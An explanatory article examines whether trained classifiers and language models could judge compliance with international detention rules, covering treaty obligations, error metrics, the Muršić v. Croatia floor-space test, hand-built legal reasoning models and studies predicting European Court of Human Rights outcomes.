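# Can a trained classifier judge whether detention and treatment rules are being met?

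## What would a classifier be asked to decide?

International law sets rules for how states must treat people they hold in prisons, police cells, immigration centres or psychiatric hospitals. Judges, inspectors and expert committees make compliance findings, which are decisions about whether a detaining authority has met a stated obligation. A classifier is a computer model that learns from labelled examples to put new cases into categories. For detention, the categories would be "breach" and "no breach", and the input would be an account of how an authority treated a person, such as a complaint, an inspector's notes or the prison's own records.

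Researchers have built many models of this kind for courts. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that set out to predict court decisions. At least 27 dealt with the European Court of Human Rights (the European Court), which rules on complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights.

### What states owe the people they detain

The ban on torture is the shortest of the main obligations. Article 7 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) forbids torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), known as the European Convention, has almost the same wording. Neither treaty lets a state suspend the ban, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The UN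 General Assembly adopted a separate Convention against Torture in 1984. In its edition of the text, *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (2007), the UN human rights office explains that this convention reaffirms the ban and adds safeguards.

Both general treaties also forbid arbitrary detention. Under Article 9 of the Covenant, a state may detain someone only on grounds and by a procedure set out in its law. Article 5 of the European Convention also lists six permitted grounds, among them a criminal conviction, reasonable suspicion of an offence and pending deportation. Detention on any other ground is a breach. Both articles require review by a judge. The police must bring anyone they arrest on a criminal charge before a judge "promptly", and every detainee, charged or not, may ask a court to rule on whether the detention is lawful. Neither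 text defines "promptly" in hours. Unlike the torture ban, these guarantees may be partly suspended by a state in an emergency, so the same facts can amount to a breach in one year and not in the next. This is one form of distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later used on.

Article 10 of the Covenant covers the conditions of custody. It requires states to treat every detained person humanely and with respect for their dignity. States must also keep accused people apart from convicted ones, except in exceptional circumstances, and juveniles apart from adults, and must make reformation and social rehabilitation the essential aim of their prison systems. The article does not specify what cells, food or medical care humane treatment requires. The Nelson Mandela Rules, the minimum standards for prisons that the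 United Nations (2015) adopted in their present form, give more detail on cells, bedding, food, exercise and health care. A few rules set a figure, but many use words like "adequate" or "suitable". The General Assembly stressed that the rules do not bind states, and their preamble accepts that not all of them can apply everywhere at all times. A prison can therefore fall short of the Mandela Rules without its government having broken a treaty, so anyone building a classifier has to choose which of the two counts as a "breach".

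The Geneva Conventions also apply in armed conflict and set their own tests. Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cite the Fourth Geneva Convention, which allows an occupying power to intern a protected civilian only for imperative reasons of security. The power must decide each case individually, and the internee must be able to challenge the decision.

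### Who judges compliance now

National courts hear complaints first, and the European Court takes a case only after the complainant has exhausted domestic remedies. The Court must give reasons for its judgments, and states agree under Article 46 of the European Convention to abide by the final judgment in any case to which they are parties. The Human Rights Committee, made up of eighteen experts elected by the member states, monitors compliance with the Covenant. It examines states' reports and individuals' complaints against states that have accepted the complaints procedure.

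Inspectors work differently. The CPT, the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, sends delegations that may enter any place of detention and talk to detainees in private. It then reports its findings and recommendations to the government, in principle confidentially. It is not a court, and its stated aim is to protect detainees rather than condemn states. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture (Optional Protocol)* set up a system of regular visits by independent international and national bodies. The ICRC visits people detained in armed conflicts and raises its findings confidentially with the detaining authority.

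None of these bodies sees much of what goes on. The CPT usually makes a periodic visit to each country once every four years, and it has made 568 visits in total under a convention that came into force in 1989. The UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which carries out the international visits under the Optional Protocol, went to eight places in 2023, according to a UN meeting record. This thin coverage is a large part of the appeal of a machine that could go through every prison's records every day.

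### From labelled cases to a verdict

A classifier learns from past cases. Each has a text, usually the facts, and a label, which is the answer for that case. For the European Court, the label is normally whether the judges found a violation. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) describes the usual format as a row of digits, one for each article of the Convention, with a 1 where the court found a violation and a 0 otherwise. A court rules only on the claims that a lawyer puts to it, so a 0 under Article 3 may mean that the judges rejected a complaint of ill-treatment or that nobody made one.

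In one of the simplest designs, the program counts how often each word appears in the facts, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score *s* between 0 and 1. The weights are arbitrary at the start. For each example the program computes a penalty, commonly −ln(*s*) if the label is "breach" and −ln(1 − *s*) if the label is "no breach". If the case is labelled "breach", the penalty is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times across all the training cases. Modern systems replace the word counts with a neural network whose output also depends on word order and context, but developers train them by the same kind of correction. The developers keep some cases out of training to test the program afterwards.

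A classifier gives each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, say 0.5, at or above which a case counts as a breach. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 will usually flag more real breaches, but also more cases in which the authority did nothing wrong. The training data cannot determine the threshold, because the choice depends on which mistake one would rather make.

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can give the same sort of verdict without any training on labelled detention cases. Its developers have trained it on huge amounts of general text, and the user writes an instruction and pastes in the facts. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), a study of Indian court cases, lists examples of such instructions. In some, the model must answer 1 if the outcome favours the person appealing and 0 if it does not. In others, it must predict whether the court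 will uphold or dismiss the appeal, and several also require the sentences that support the answer. A prompted model may have no task labels to inspect and no visible score or threshold, and rewording the prompt can change the verdict. It is still a classifier, because it sorts cases into the same two categories and one can count its mistakes in the same way.

### Counting the mistakes

A missed breach is a finding of compliance where the authority in fact broke the obligation. A false alarm is a finding of breach where the authority in fact met it. Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 cases, with these invented results:

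| | Breach in fact | No breach in fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output: "breach" | 70 | 50 (false alarms) | 120 |
| Classifier's output: "no breach" | 30 (missed breaches) | 850 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, which here is 70 plus 850 out of 1,000, or 92%. The base rate, the share of all cases in which there really is a breach, is 10%. A program that always answered "no breach" would therefore be 90% accurate, only two percentage points below the classifier, without finding any breaches.

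For this reason researchers often report F1, which leaves out the 850 correct clearances. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are right (70 of 120, or 58%), with recall, the share of real breaches that the classifier detects (70 of 100, or 70%). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.64. The program that always prints "no breach" scores zero. However, F1 gives equal weight to a missed breach and a false alarm, which is hard to defend if an alarm only sends an inspector to the prison while a miss leaves someone in unlawful detention.

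Accuracy and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of cases that are breaches. If the same classifier were used where half the cases are breaches, and it still missed 30% of them and raised a false alarm in about 5.6% of the others, its accuracy would fall to 82% and its F1 would rise to 0.80. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases behind it, and the complaints that reach a court are not a random sample of what happens in cells.

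### Four tasks under one name

If a prisoner complains that he spent the summer with five other men in a cell built for two, a machine could do at least four different things with his case. People who talk about "AI for human rights" do not always say which one they mean.

A classifier could measure conditions of detention, such as the floor space per man, the temperature, or how many hours the door stayed shut. Human-rights monitors already use software this way outside prisons. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in International Human Rights Law* (Dulka, 2023) gives the example of satellite imaging used to quantify the destruction of villages in Darfur. The output is a factual measurement, and someone would still have to decide whether holding six men in that space at that temperature amounts to degrading treatment.

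A classifier could triage complaints, ordering them for human attention without deciding them. It might group complaints from the same prison or move one up the queue. Fikfak (2021) reported that the European Court's president, Robert Spano, said in 2021 that the Court was looking into algorithmic help with new applications. Triage is risky because, under Article 27 of the European Convention, a single judge may declare a complaint inadmissible, and that decision is final. If the judge relies on a program that has marked the complaint as hopeless, the case can end without anyone having ruled on the conditions it describes.

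Forecasting what a court will decide is another separate task. The prisoner's lawyer might want a forecast before advising him to settle, and it would have to rest on material that exists before the judgment. Most research models do not use such material. Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of the 171 papers they reviewed did, while the typical model took its "facts" from the finished judgment, as written by the judges. Part of the problem is that "prediction" in machine learning means little more than classification. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, proposed keeping "forecasting" for future cases and using other terms for work on past ones. Even a genuine forecast is about the court's decision and not the prison's conduct, so it can be accurate when the court gets the case wrong.

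The remaining task is to make a finding with legal effect, which obliges the government to act and may entitle the prisoner to compensation. *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholars Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer, considers six functions that automation could serve at human-rights courts. They welcome it for digitising documents, checking fixed criteria such as time limits at registration, and clustering similar complaints. In general they favour tools whose recommendations a judge is free to reject, but they oppose even these for deciding whether a state has violated a treaty, including algorithms that predict the answer.

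### The state's conduct and the detainee's risk

A compliance classifier would score the detaining authority, whereas much of the public argument about algorithms and detention concerns tools that score the detainee. The UN Secretary-General's report *Human rights in the administration of justice* (2024) describes risk assessments that help officials decide on bail, prison or another sanction. One office can use both kinds of tool. The same report mentions that the UN's drugs and crime agency is digitalising risk and needs assessments for prisons in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, together with audit tools based on the Mandela Rules.

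Risk tools and compliance classifiers differ in who suffers from a mistake. If a risk tool wrongly rates a man as dangerous, he may stay locked up. A compliance classifier that wrongly reports a breach burdens the authority at first, while a missed breach harms the prisoner. The tools also learn from different labels. A risk tool learns from events, such as whether a released person failed to appear in court, whereas a compliance classifier learns from somebody's judgement of whether the treatment was acceptable.

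The Human Rights Committee holds that a decision to detain must rest on reasons specific to the individual. The United Nations report argues that fully algorithmic decisions cannot meet this test, because they rest on generalisations about groups. A government that jails people on a risk score alone may therefore breach the ban on arbitrary detention, and a court or a compliance classifier might have to assess whether it does.

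### Accuracy and authority

Counts like those in the table can measure how often a classifier's verdicts are right, provided one trusts the labels. However accurate the classifier is, the law determines whether anyone may treat its verdicts as compliance findings. A final judgment of the European Court binds the state concerned even if the judges made a mistake. A classifier's output would bind nobody unless a treaty or statute gave it that force, even if the classifier had agreed with the Court in every case for ten years.

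Some lawyers think no gain in accuracy could justify such a statute. Hackett and Comninos set out the ICRC's view that the law of armed conflict requires humans to make legal determinations, because the law places its duties on humans and the states or armed groups they represent. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, reach a related conclusion about judges. They argue that a prediction helps in an individual case only if it comes with a legal justification, and that only the justification should matter to the judge. If they are right, a model that improved from 80% to 99% accuracy but still gave no legal reasons would be no more useful to a judge than before.

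An inspectorate deciding which prison to visit next is in an easier position. Under the Mandela Rules, inspectors should already be free to choose where they go, so a classifier's suggestion needs no legal force. But they need to know how many breaches the classifier misses.

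## Which detention rules can a machine check?

Where a detention rule contains a number, a program can compare that number with a prison's records without learning anything from past cases. But many such rules also contain words that call for judgement, including these four:

| Subject | Number | Records needed | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space in a shared cell | 3 square metres per person (European Court) | Cell area and daily headcount | Do other conditions make up for the lack of space? |
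| Outdoor exercise | 1 hour a day (Mandela Rules) | Times in and out of the yard | Was the exercise "suitable", and did the weather permit it? |
| Solitary confinement | 22 hours a day, for at most 15 days in a row (Mandela Rules) | Times in and out of the cell | Did the prisoner have "meaningful human contact"? |
| First hearing before a judge | 48 hours (Human Rights Committee) | Times of arrest and hearing | Did exceptional circumstances justify a longer delay? |

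The time limit for bringing a suspect before a judge depends on which body set it. In its 2014 guidance on Article 9 of the Covenant, the Human Rights Committee says 48 hours is ordinarily enough. The European Court allows more time. In *Brogan v. the United Kingdom* (1988) it held that four days and six hours was too long, and it has since treated four days as the maximum. A program should therefore flag a 60-hour delay under the Covenant but not necessarily under the European Convention.

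### Solitary confinement

The United Nations rules define solitary confinement as holding a prisoner for 22 hours or more a day "without meaningful human contact". They ban prolonged solitary confinement, which lasts more than 15 consecutive days. The rules do not define meaningful human contact, though Mulgrew stresses that prison policymakers and staff need to understand what it is.

Suppose a door log shows that a man spent 23 hours a day in his cell for 16 days, and the visitors' book shows that his sister talked to him for 40 minutes through a glass screen on the ninth day. If the visit was meaningful contact, it split his solitary confinement into periods of eight and seven days, and the prison stayed within the limit. If it was not, he spent 16 consecutive days in solitary confinement and the prison broke the ban. Experts who met at the University of Essex proposed in 2017 that meaningful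 contact should be face to face, without physical barriers, and more than fleeting. The visit does not count under that definition, but the term is disputed, so a programmer who adopts the definition is taking a side.

A program that checks the 22-hour figure using only the cell-door log can report compliance even when the man has met nobody. For example, if the prison lets him walk alone in a yard for two hours and ten minutes a day, he spends less than 22 hours in his cell.

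### *Muršić v. Croatia*

The European Court of Human Rights' leading case on prison overcrowding shows how far calculation can settle whether a detention rule was met. Kristijan Muršić, who was held in Bjelovar Prison in Croatia from October 2009 to March 2011, complained that his cells were too small. *Case of Muršić v. Croatia* (2015), the Court's first judgment in his case, records that Croatian law required at least 4 square metres per prisoner. The national ombudsman found that his accommodation had fallen short of the statute, but a county court held that a temporary shortfall did not automatically violate his rights. The 2015 judgment, by a Chamber of seven judges, found no breach of Article 3. In October 2016 the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges that rehears important cases, found a breach for part of his stay.

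The Grand Chamber's test for shared cells can be written as steps:

1. *Arithmetic.* For each day, take the floor area of the cell, subtract the toilet area, leave in the space that furniture occupies, and divide by the number of people in the cell.
2. *Judgement.* Ask whether the detainees could still move around normally.
3. *Arithmetic.* Compare the result with 3 and 4 square metres.
4. *Judgement, at 3 square metres or more.* Between 3 and 4, find a breach if the lack of space comes with other poor physical conditions, such as too little daylight, ventilation, outdoor exercise or privacy in the toilet. Above 4, space is no longer a problem in itself, but the other conditions may still amount to a breach.
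5. *Judgement, below 3 square metres.* Presume a breach. The government can normally rebut the presumption only by proving three things together: that the reductions in space were short, occasional and minor; that the prisoner had enough freedom of movement and adequate activities outside the cell; and that the prison was generally appropriate, with nothing else making his conditions worse.

So the arithmetic ends at step 3, and on neither side of the line does it deliver a verdict.

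Even step 1 requires a legal choice about whether to count the toilet as floor space. The government's figures in the 2015 judgment include it, and give Muršić 2.86 square metres for 27 days in the summer of 2010, when eight men shared cell 8. The Grand Chamber excluded it and arrived at 2.62. That implies a usable area of about 21 square metres, so when seven men shared the cell, as they did on 92 days, each had almost exactly 3. The Grand Chamber did not count those days as below the limit, but a program that rounded the figure to 2.99 would have reported a further run of 32 days below it, from 28 January to 28 February 2011. The parties also disagreed about the measurements, which a formula cannot resolve. Muršić said that he had spent eleven months with seven other men in a cell of 18 square metres including the toilet, or 2.25 each.

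These are the periods for which the government's own figures were below 3 square metres, with the Grand Chamber's findings:

| Period | Days | Square metres per man, toilet included | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2010 | 1 | 2.86 | No |
| 3–5 July | 3 | 2.86 | No |
| 18 July–13 August | 27 | 2.86 | Yes |
| 31 August–2 September | 3 | 2.80 | No |
| 19–26 November | 8 | 2.80 | No |
| 10–12 December | 3 | 2.86 | No |
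| 22–24 December | 3 | 2.86 | No |
| 24–25 February 2011 | 2 | 2.86 | No |

The breach differs from the other periods in duration rather than floor space, since Muršić had slightly less room in November than in the summer. For the shorter periods, the majority accepted that the reductions were short and minor, that the prison was adequate overall and that he had enough freedom outside the cell. According to the government, he could leave it for three hours every afternoon and use a gym and a basketball court. He had the same freedom during the 27 days, but that period was too long to count as short. The government had to prove all three conditions, so his freedom outside the cell was not enough to avoid a breach.

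The European Court of Human Rights later applied the *Muršić* test to another Croatian prisoner. The government argued that he spent only seven to nine hours a night in his cell and otherwise worked or moved freely around his ward, and it cited a 2009 judgment that had found no violation in similar circumstances. The Court restated the *Muršić* presumption and its three conditions, all of which must be met to rebut it. Long hours outside the cell can satisfy only one of them.

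To automate step 5, a programmer would need to know how many days count as "short". The findings in *Muršić* fit any cut-off between 8 and 27 days, and the judgment does not specify one. The judges unanimously found a breach over the 27 days but split ten to seven on the shorter periods, where seven would have found a breach in at least some cases.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a test like "3 square metres" a rule and a test like "degrading treatment" a standard. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set a speed limit before anyone drives, but if the law only bans "excessive speed", a judge decides afterwards what counts as excessive. A rule takes more work to write, because the right answer has to be found in advance, while a standard takes more work each time someone follows or applies it. Rules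 are therefore worth the extra work where the same situation keeps coming up. Prison crowding comes up in every shared cell every night, which helps explain why judges who started from a ban on "inhuman or degrading treatment" ended up with a figure in square metres.

Kaplow also pointed out that a rule need not be simple. The Grand Chamber could have written a detailed one, such as allowing a prisoner to be held in between 2.5 and 3 square metres for at most ten days if he can leave his cell for three hours a day. A program could check that completely. The judges instead used open-ended terms and left later courts to interpret them. Frederick Schauer (2003), in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards*, expected this sort of mixture, arguing that people who apply the law tend to add exceptions to rules and make standards more precise, so that the two become more alike.

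In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett replied to the older debate by predicting that the choice between rules and standards would become unnecessary once machines could predict outcomes easily. Lawmakers would state a broad aim, and software would turn it into a precise instruction for each situation, which they called a microdirective. A prison governor might learn on the ninth day that keeping eight men in cell 8 would become unlawful on the twelfth. That warning would be useful to him, and better for the prisoners than a judgment six years later. But the software needs some basis for choosing the twelfth day. If it estimates the cut-off from other judgments, the instruction is a forecast of what the Court would do. Developers who choose the cut-off themselves have made a rule that no lawmaker adopted.

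This suggests an argument against using trained classifiers to judge compliance at all. If a rule sets a fixed number, a calculation is enough. A trained model is needed mainly for vague rules, where judges disagree and the labels are least reliable.

*Muršić* supports both halves of the argument. Space per person is simple arithmetic, here 21 divided by eight, and should not be left to a trained model. A model trained on the findings above to learn the space limit would be given 2.80 square metres labelled "no breach" and the larger 2.86 labelled "breach". For the vague part, the same 27 days would be labelled "no breach" in a dataset compiled in 2015 and "breach" in one compiled two years later.

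The argument leaves out the work of getting the numbers. Complaints, medical notes and incident reports often give dates and times in ordinary sentences, and a person or program has to extract them before a formula can use them. A language model can do this, and the labels for this task are comparatively reliable because two people who read the same report will normally agree on the date in it. The argument also treats all vague terms alike, though some may be much easier for a classifier to learn than others. Researchers have tested both points by building models that split a legal test into parts.

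### Models built by hand

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, took this approach to Article 6 of the European Convention, the right to a fair trial. They built their program from lawyers' guides to the article rather than training it on examples. It uses a tree with the verdict at the top, the main legal issues beneath it, then the factors that bear on each issue, and at the bottom questions for the user, such as whether the authorities prevented the defendant from seeing a lawyer. Every point in the tree has a condition that depends only on the points directly below it. For instance, the program accepts that a trial was "fair and public" only if it has accepted, among other things, that the court was independent and impartial, that the case took a reasonable time, and that both sides had equal opportunities. The program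 prints each step, so a lawyer can see which answer produced the result. If the law changes, a programmer can rewrite one condition without changing the rest.

Of 30 new cases, half of them violations, the program gave the same answer as the Court in 29. Collenette and colleagues report 97% agreement over 40 cases, including ten from an earlier test. They traced the one error, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, to a single factor they had entered incorrectly. They compare their result with the 84% reached on 80 Article 6 cases by a classifier that Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained on the wording of judgments.

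That comparison makes the hand-built program look better than it should, because the two systems did different tasks. The trained classifier had to reach a verdict from text. For the hand-built program, the researchers read each finished judgment and entered the factors themselves. The 97% result shows that, if an expert who can read the Court's judgment supplies the factors, the tree combines them as the Court does. The program cannot weigh evidence, and its designers say the user must do so.

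Answering a list of questions need not take more effort than using a text classifier, because somebody, usually the court, has to write up the facts for the classifier too. But the questions can contain much of the legal decision. A later version of the Article 6 tree has end points like "Delays Justified", "Evidence Fairly Obtained" and "Fair Balance in Presenting Case". A clerk can record that a trial took six years without deciding whether the delay was justified. Atkinson, Collenette and Bench-Capon acknowledged that the questions in their earlier tool required considerable knowledge and experience of the Convention, and worked with an expert to break them into simpler ones.

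They did so for admissibility, the stage at which the Court decides whether to examine a complaint. Many of the tests are formal, such as whether the applicant went through the national courts first and applied in time, but some still require judgement, such as whether a complaint is "manifestly ill-founded". Collenette and colleagues showed a web version of the tool to 14 lawyers, and nearly all found it useful, but the survey did not measure how often the tool was right.

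### Getting a machine to supply the answers

A hand-built model saves little work in a prison system with thousands of complaints if people have to answer its questions. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, therefore tried to train neural networks to do part of the answering. They paid 27 final-year law students to read the legal reasoning in 695 Article 6 judgments and mark which of 5 issues and 18 narrower factors each one raised, and whether the state had satisfied them. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.55 and 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mumford and colleagues consider that substantial for so many categories. The labels still contain a good deal of disagreement, although the students had the Court's own reasoning in front of them.

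The networks had the easier task of predicting, from the facts alone, whether a case raised a given issue or factor, regardless of how the Court decided it. Their average F1 score was 0.55 for the five broad issues and 0.37 for the narrower factors. Their accuracy on the factors was 88%, slightly below the 89% that a program would have reached by always giving the more common answer. Results varied widely, and the networks did worst on rare factors, which may be the ones that matter most in detention cases.

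Language models have improved a lot since then, and Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, tested three recent ones on a different area of law. Under Dutch insolvency law, the official who winds up a bankrupt business can cancel earlier deals that harmed its creditors. Boven and colleagues hand-coded the structure of the law with help from a practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models read the facts, extract the dates and decide the vague terms, optionally consulting earlier judgments, and the code then works out whether the official can cancel the deal. A similar program for detention rules would do the *Muršić* arithmetic in code and use a language model to decide whether 27 days is short.

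The system reached the right verdict in six or seven of ten cases, depending on the model. The cases were harder than average, since most came from a journal that selects legally interesting ones, and ten is too few to rank the models. The differences in scores between the vague terms are more informative. The best F1 was 0.89 for whether a deal was voluntary and 0.86 for whether it harmed creditors, but no model scored above 0.25 for whether the parties knew or should have known about the harm. Lawyers need earlier judgments to interpret all three terms, so vagueness alone does not explain why the models failed on knowledge. In one of those cases, the court treated the debtor's knowledge as established because the other side had not disputed it properly, which was hard to infer from the facts the models received. A classifier would face the same difficulty under *Muršić*, where a government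 that gives a prisoner less than 3 square metres loses if it fails to prove its case, whatever conditions in the prison were really like.

Access to earlier judgments did not clearly improve the scores. In one case, two models used the same precedent but gave opposite answers about whether creditors had suffered.

The coded part got a date comparison right that a language model got wrong. The law presumes knowledge for certain deals made within a year before the bankruptcy. One model's explanation placed a deal from 2005 within a year of a bankruptcy in 2009. The code compared the two dates and correctly did not apply the presumption. The final verdict was still wrong because the model had also misjudged what the debtor knew. This is a good reason to have ordinary code count days or square metres, even when a language model reads the file. Writing the code still involved small legal decisions,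 such as which date falls one year before 29 February.

A hand-built program for the *Muršić* test would be short. It would calculate the space per man, find every run of days below 3 square metres, and have the user judge whether each reduction was short, occasional and minor. The Grand Chamber judged that the reduction in summer 2010 was not, so the program would print "breach". The Chamber that heard the case in 2015 had the same dates and headcounts but found no violation. If its judges had answered yes to that question and the test's other questions, the program would have printed "no breach" with an equally clear explanation.

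## How well do classifiers match human-rights courts, and do they apply the law?

A classifier trained on past judgments produces answers to the hardest questions, which a hand-built program leaves to its user. It does this by finding patterns in the wording of decided cases. Researchers have mostly tried this on the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes its judgments online in a standard layout, with separate headings for the facts, the legal argument and the outcome.

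### The 79% result

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016). They used 584 cases in English: 250 under Article 3, which bans torture and degrading treatment; 80 under Article 6, which covers fair trials; and 254 under Article 8, which protects private and family life. For each article they picked equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

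The program ignored grammar. It counted the 2,000 most common words and short phrases, and grouped phrases that occur in similar contexts into 30 "topics". A simple classifier then learned a weight for each phrase or topic, positive if it suggested a violation and negative if it suggested no violation. Aletras and colleagues trained the classifier on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the other tenth, and repeated this until every case had been used for testing. Using the facts and the topics together, the classifier agreed with the Court in 79% of cases on average: 84% for Article 6, 78% for Article 8 and 75% for Article 3, the article that matters most to prisoners.

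Some of the weights made legal sense. A topic about long prison sentences counted against a violation, and the Court usually holds that a long sentence is not in itself inhuman. Another topic that counted against a violation came largely from cases about deaths. In those cases the Court concentrates on the right to life, under Article 2, and rarely rules separately on ill-treatment. The classifier's answer matched the label, but a "no violation" label in such a case is not evidence that the authorities treated the dead person acceptably.

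In the same experiment, the facts section predicted outcomes more accurately than the legal section did (76% against 62%). Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But the comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because 360 of the 584 cases had no legal section to learn from.

### The commonest answer

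The Court finds violations far more often than non-violations. O'Sullivan and Beel (2019), in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, built separate models for 12 articles of the Convention, using software to choose among 15 learning algorithms. They tested the models on judgments in roughly the Court's past proportions, which for Article 3 meant 175 violations and 27 non-violations. Across all the articles, the models were right 69% of the time. Always predicting the most common past outcome for each article, usually "violation", was right 87% of the time. The models did better than this rule for only three articles, which had 9, 40 and 3 test cases.

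This is partly because O'Sullivan and Beel trained the models on equal numbers of violations and non-violations. A model trained this way tends to predict "no violation" too often when only 13% of the new cases are non-violations. On average, the models missed about 31% of the violations. When they predicted a violation, they were usually right, with precision above 90% for seven of the articles. But high precision is easy to reach when most cases are violations. Under Article 3, violations predicted at random would have been correct 87% of the time.

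A classifier's accuracy is evidence of skill only if it beats the accuracy of a program that gives the same answer every time, which depends on the cases being tested. In 2015, the Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, most of them by a single judge, according to figures that Aletras and colleagues took from the Court. A program that always answered "violation" would do well on the 891 judgments but would almost never agree with the Court on the other applications.

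Researchers cannot train a classifier on most of the rejected applications because the Court does not publish them. Rejections would also make poor labels. Many applications fail on formal grounds such as late filing, so a rejection does not mean that the authority behaved lawfully. The published scores therefore give little idea of how a classifier would perform on complaints as they arrive from prisons.

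### Claims that fail

A compliance classifier has to recognise unfounded complaints as well as justified ones. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* separated the claims that the European Court had rejected from those that nobody had made. A standard neural network reached an F1 of 0.75 on violations the court found, but the best version of the same design reached only 0.10 on rejected claims, slightly below the 0.11 from random guessing.

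For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the data contained more rejected claims than upheld ones, yet the simpler models did not identify any of the rejected claims, so a shortage of examples does not seem to be the main cause of these errors. The paper suggests that they occur because successful claims resemble one another, while each unsuccessful claim tends to fail for its own reason. Lawyers build claims on earlier cases that the applicant won, so to reject a claim, judges usually have to identify what makes the new case different.

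In *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, for example, the state placed children in foster care after their religious parents had caned them, and the Court found no breach of the parents' right to family life. The Court had found a breach in an earlier Swiss case that also involved religion and alleged violence at home, because the state wanted to send a child to the father against the mother's wishes. A lawyer can see that the German authorities were protecting children from their parents. The best of the simpler models, which had trained on the Swiss case, got *Wetjen* wrong.

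A redesigned model estimated which articles the applicant's lawyer would invoke and whether the judges would uphold each claim, then calculated the chance of a rejection from the two. This raised the F1 for rejected claims to 0.24 and gave the right answer in *Wetjen*. The paper does not claim that the model learned any law, since the improvement came from combining two fairly easy predictions.

Prison cases often depend on differences of this kind. In *Muršić*, similar crowding was a breach when it lasted 27 days but not when it lasted eight. A model that had learned only that cramped cells are associated with violations would not have distinguished the two periods.

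### Facts written after the outcome

All the experiments described so far took their facts from the finished judgment. Aletras and colleagues admitted that the Court might choose and phrase the facts to fit the result, but gave three reasons to think the problem was limited. The Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have established. It has to appear impartial, so it is unlikely to leave out something crucial. In the vast majority of cases, the two sides seem to disagree about the law rather than the facts.

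In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (2018), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell criticised the method, comparing it to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional analysis of what was on the plate. They pointed out that a judge writing a judgment knows which version of the facts will support it, and that the parties may have described events quite differently beforehand. The third defence is especially doubtful for prisons, since the sides in *Muršić* disagreed even about the size of a cell.

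Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), who included a specialist in the Court's case law, suggest in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* how the outcome can affect the Court's account of the facts. The Court may dwell on what the national authorities failed to do if it goes on to find a violation, and on their efforts to bring national law into line with the Convention if it finds none. A classifier can learn this difference in emphasis without learning when failures amount to a breach.

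The European Court happens to publish some documents early enough to test how much this matters. When it decides that an application deserves an answer, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with a list of questions, such as whether "cramped prison conditions" amounted to degrading treatment. It does this for perhaps 15 to 20% of applications, often years before judgment. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained three kinds of model on these early summaries and the same three kinds on the facts from the eventual judgments in the same cases. The task was to tell whether the Court found a violation of any article. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three models, with the share that always answering "violation" would have got right:

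| Year of decision | Test cases | Facts from the judgment | Early summary | Always "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 519 | 78–87% | 66–68% | 60% |
| 2019 | 540 | 79–92% | 61–67% | 58% |
| 2020 | 509 | 56–62% | 60–65% | 67% |

In 2018 and 2019, the models lost most of their advantage over the constant answer when they used the early summaries instead of the judgments. Smaller experiments on 2016 and 2017 showed the same gap. Neural networks generally beat a plain word-counting model on the judgments, but not on the summaries. In 2020, accuracy on the judgments fell sharply, and no model matched the constant answer on either text. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length and vocabulary of the cases, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, but could not explain the 2020 results.

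Length does not explain the gap either, since cutting the judgment facts to the size of the summaries made little difference to the word-counting model. The judgment's facts may reflect the outcome, or they may be better because the government has given its side by then. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. An inspectorate judging a new complaint would have neither advantage. It might also lack a document as orderly as the summaries, which the Court prepares in a uniform style. Medvedeva and colleagues expect forecasts from other early material to be harder still.

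*JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website where the same research group predicts the outcomes of pending cases and later shows its predictions beside the real decisions. The predictions were around 70% accurate. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns that the forecasts rest on only part of what the judges will consider and may encourage lawyers to plan their cases around something other than the legal merits.

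### Misleading cues

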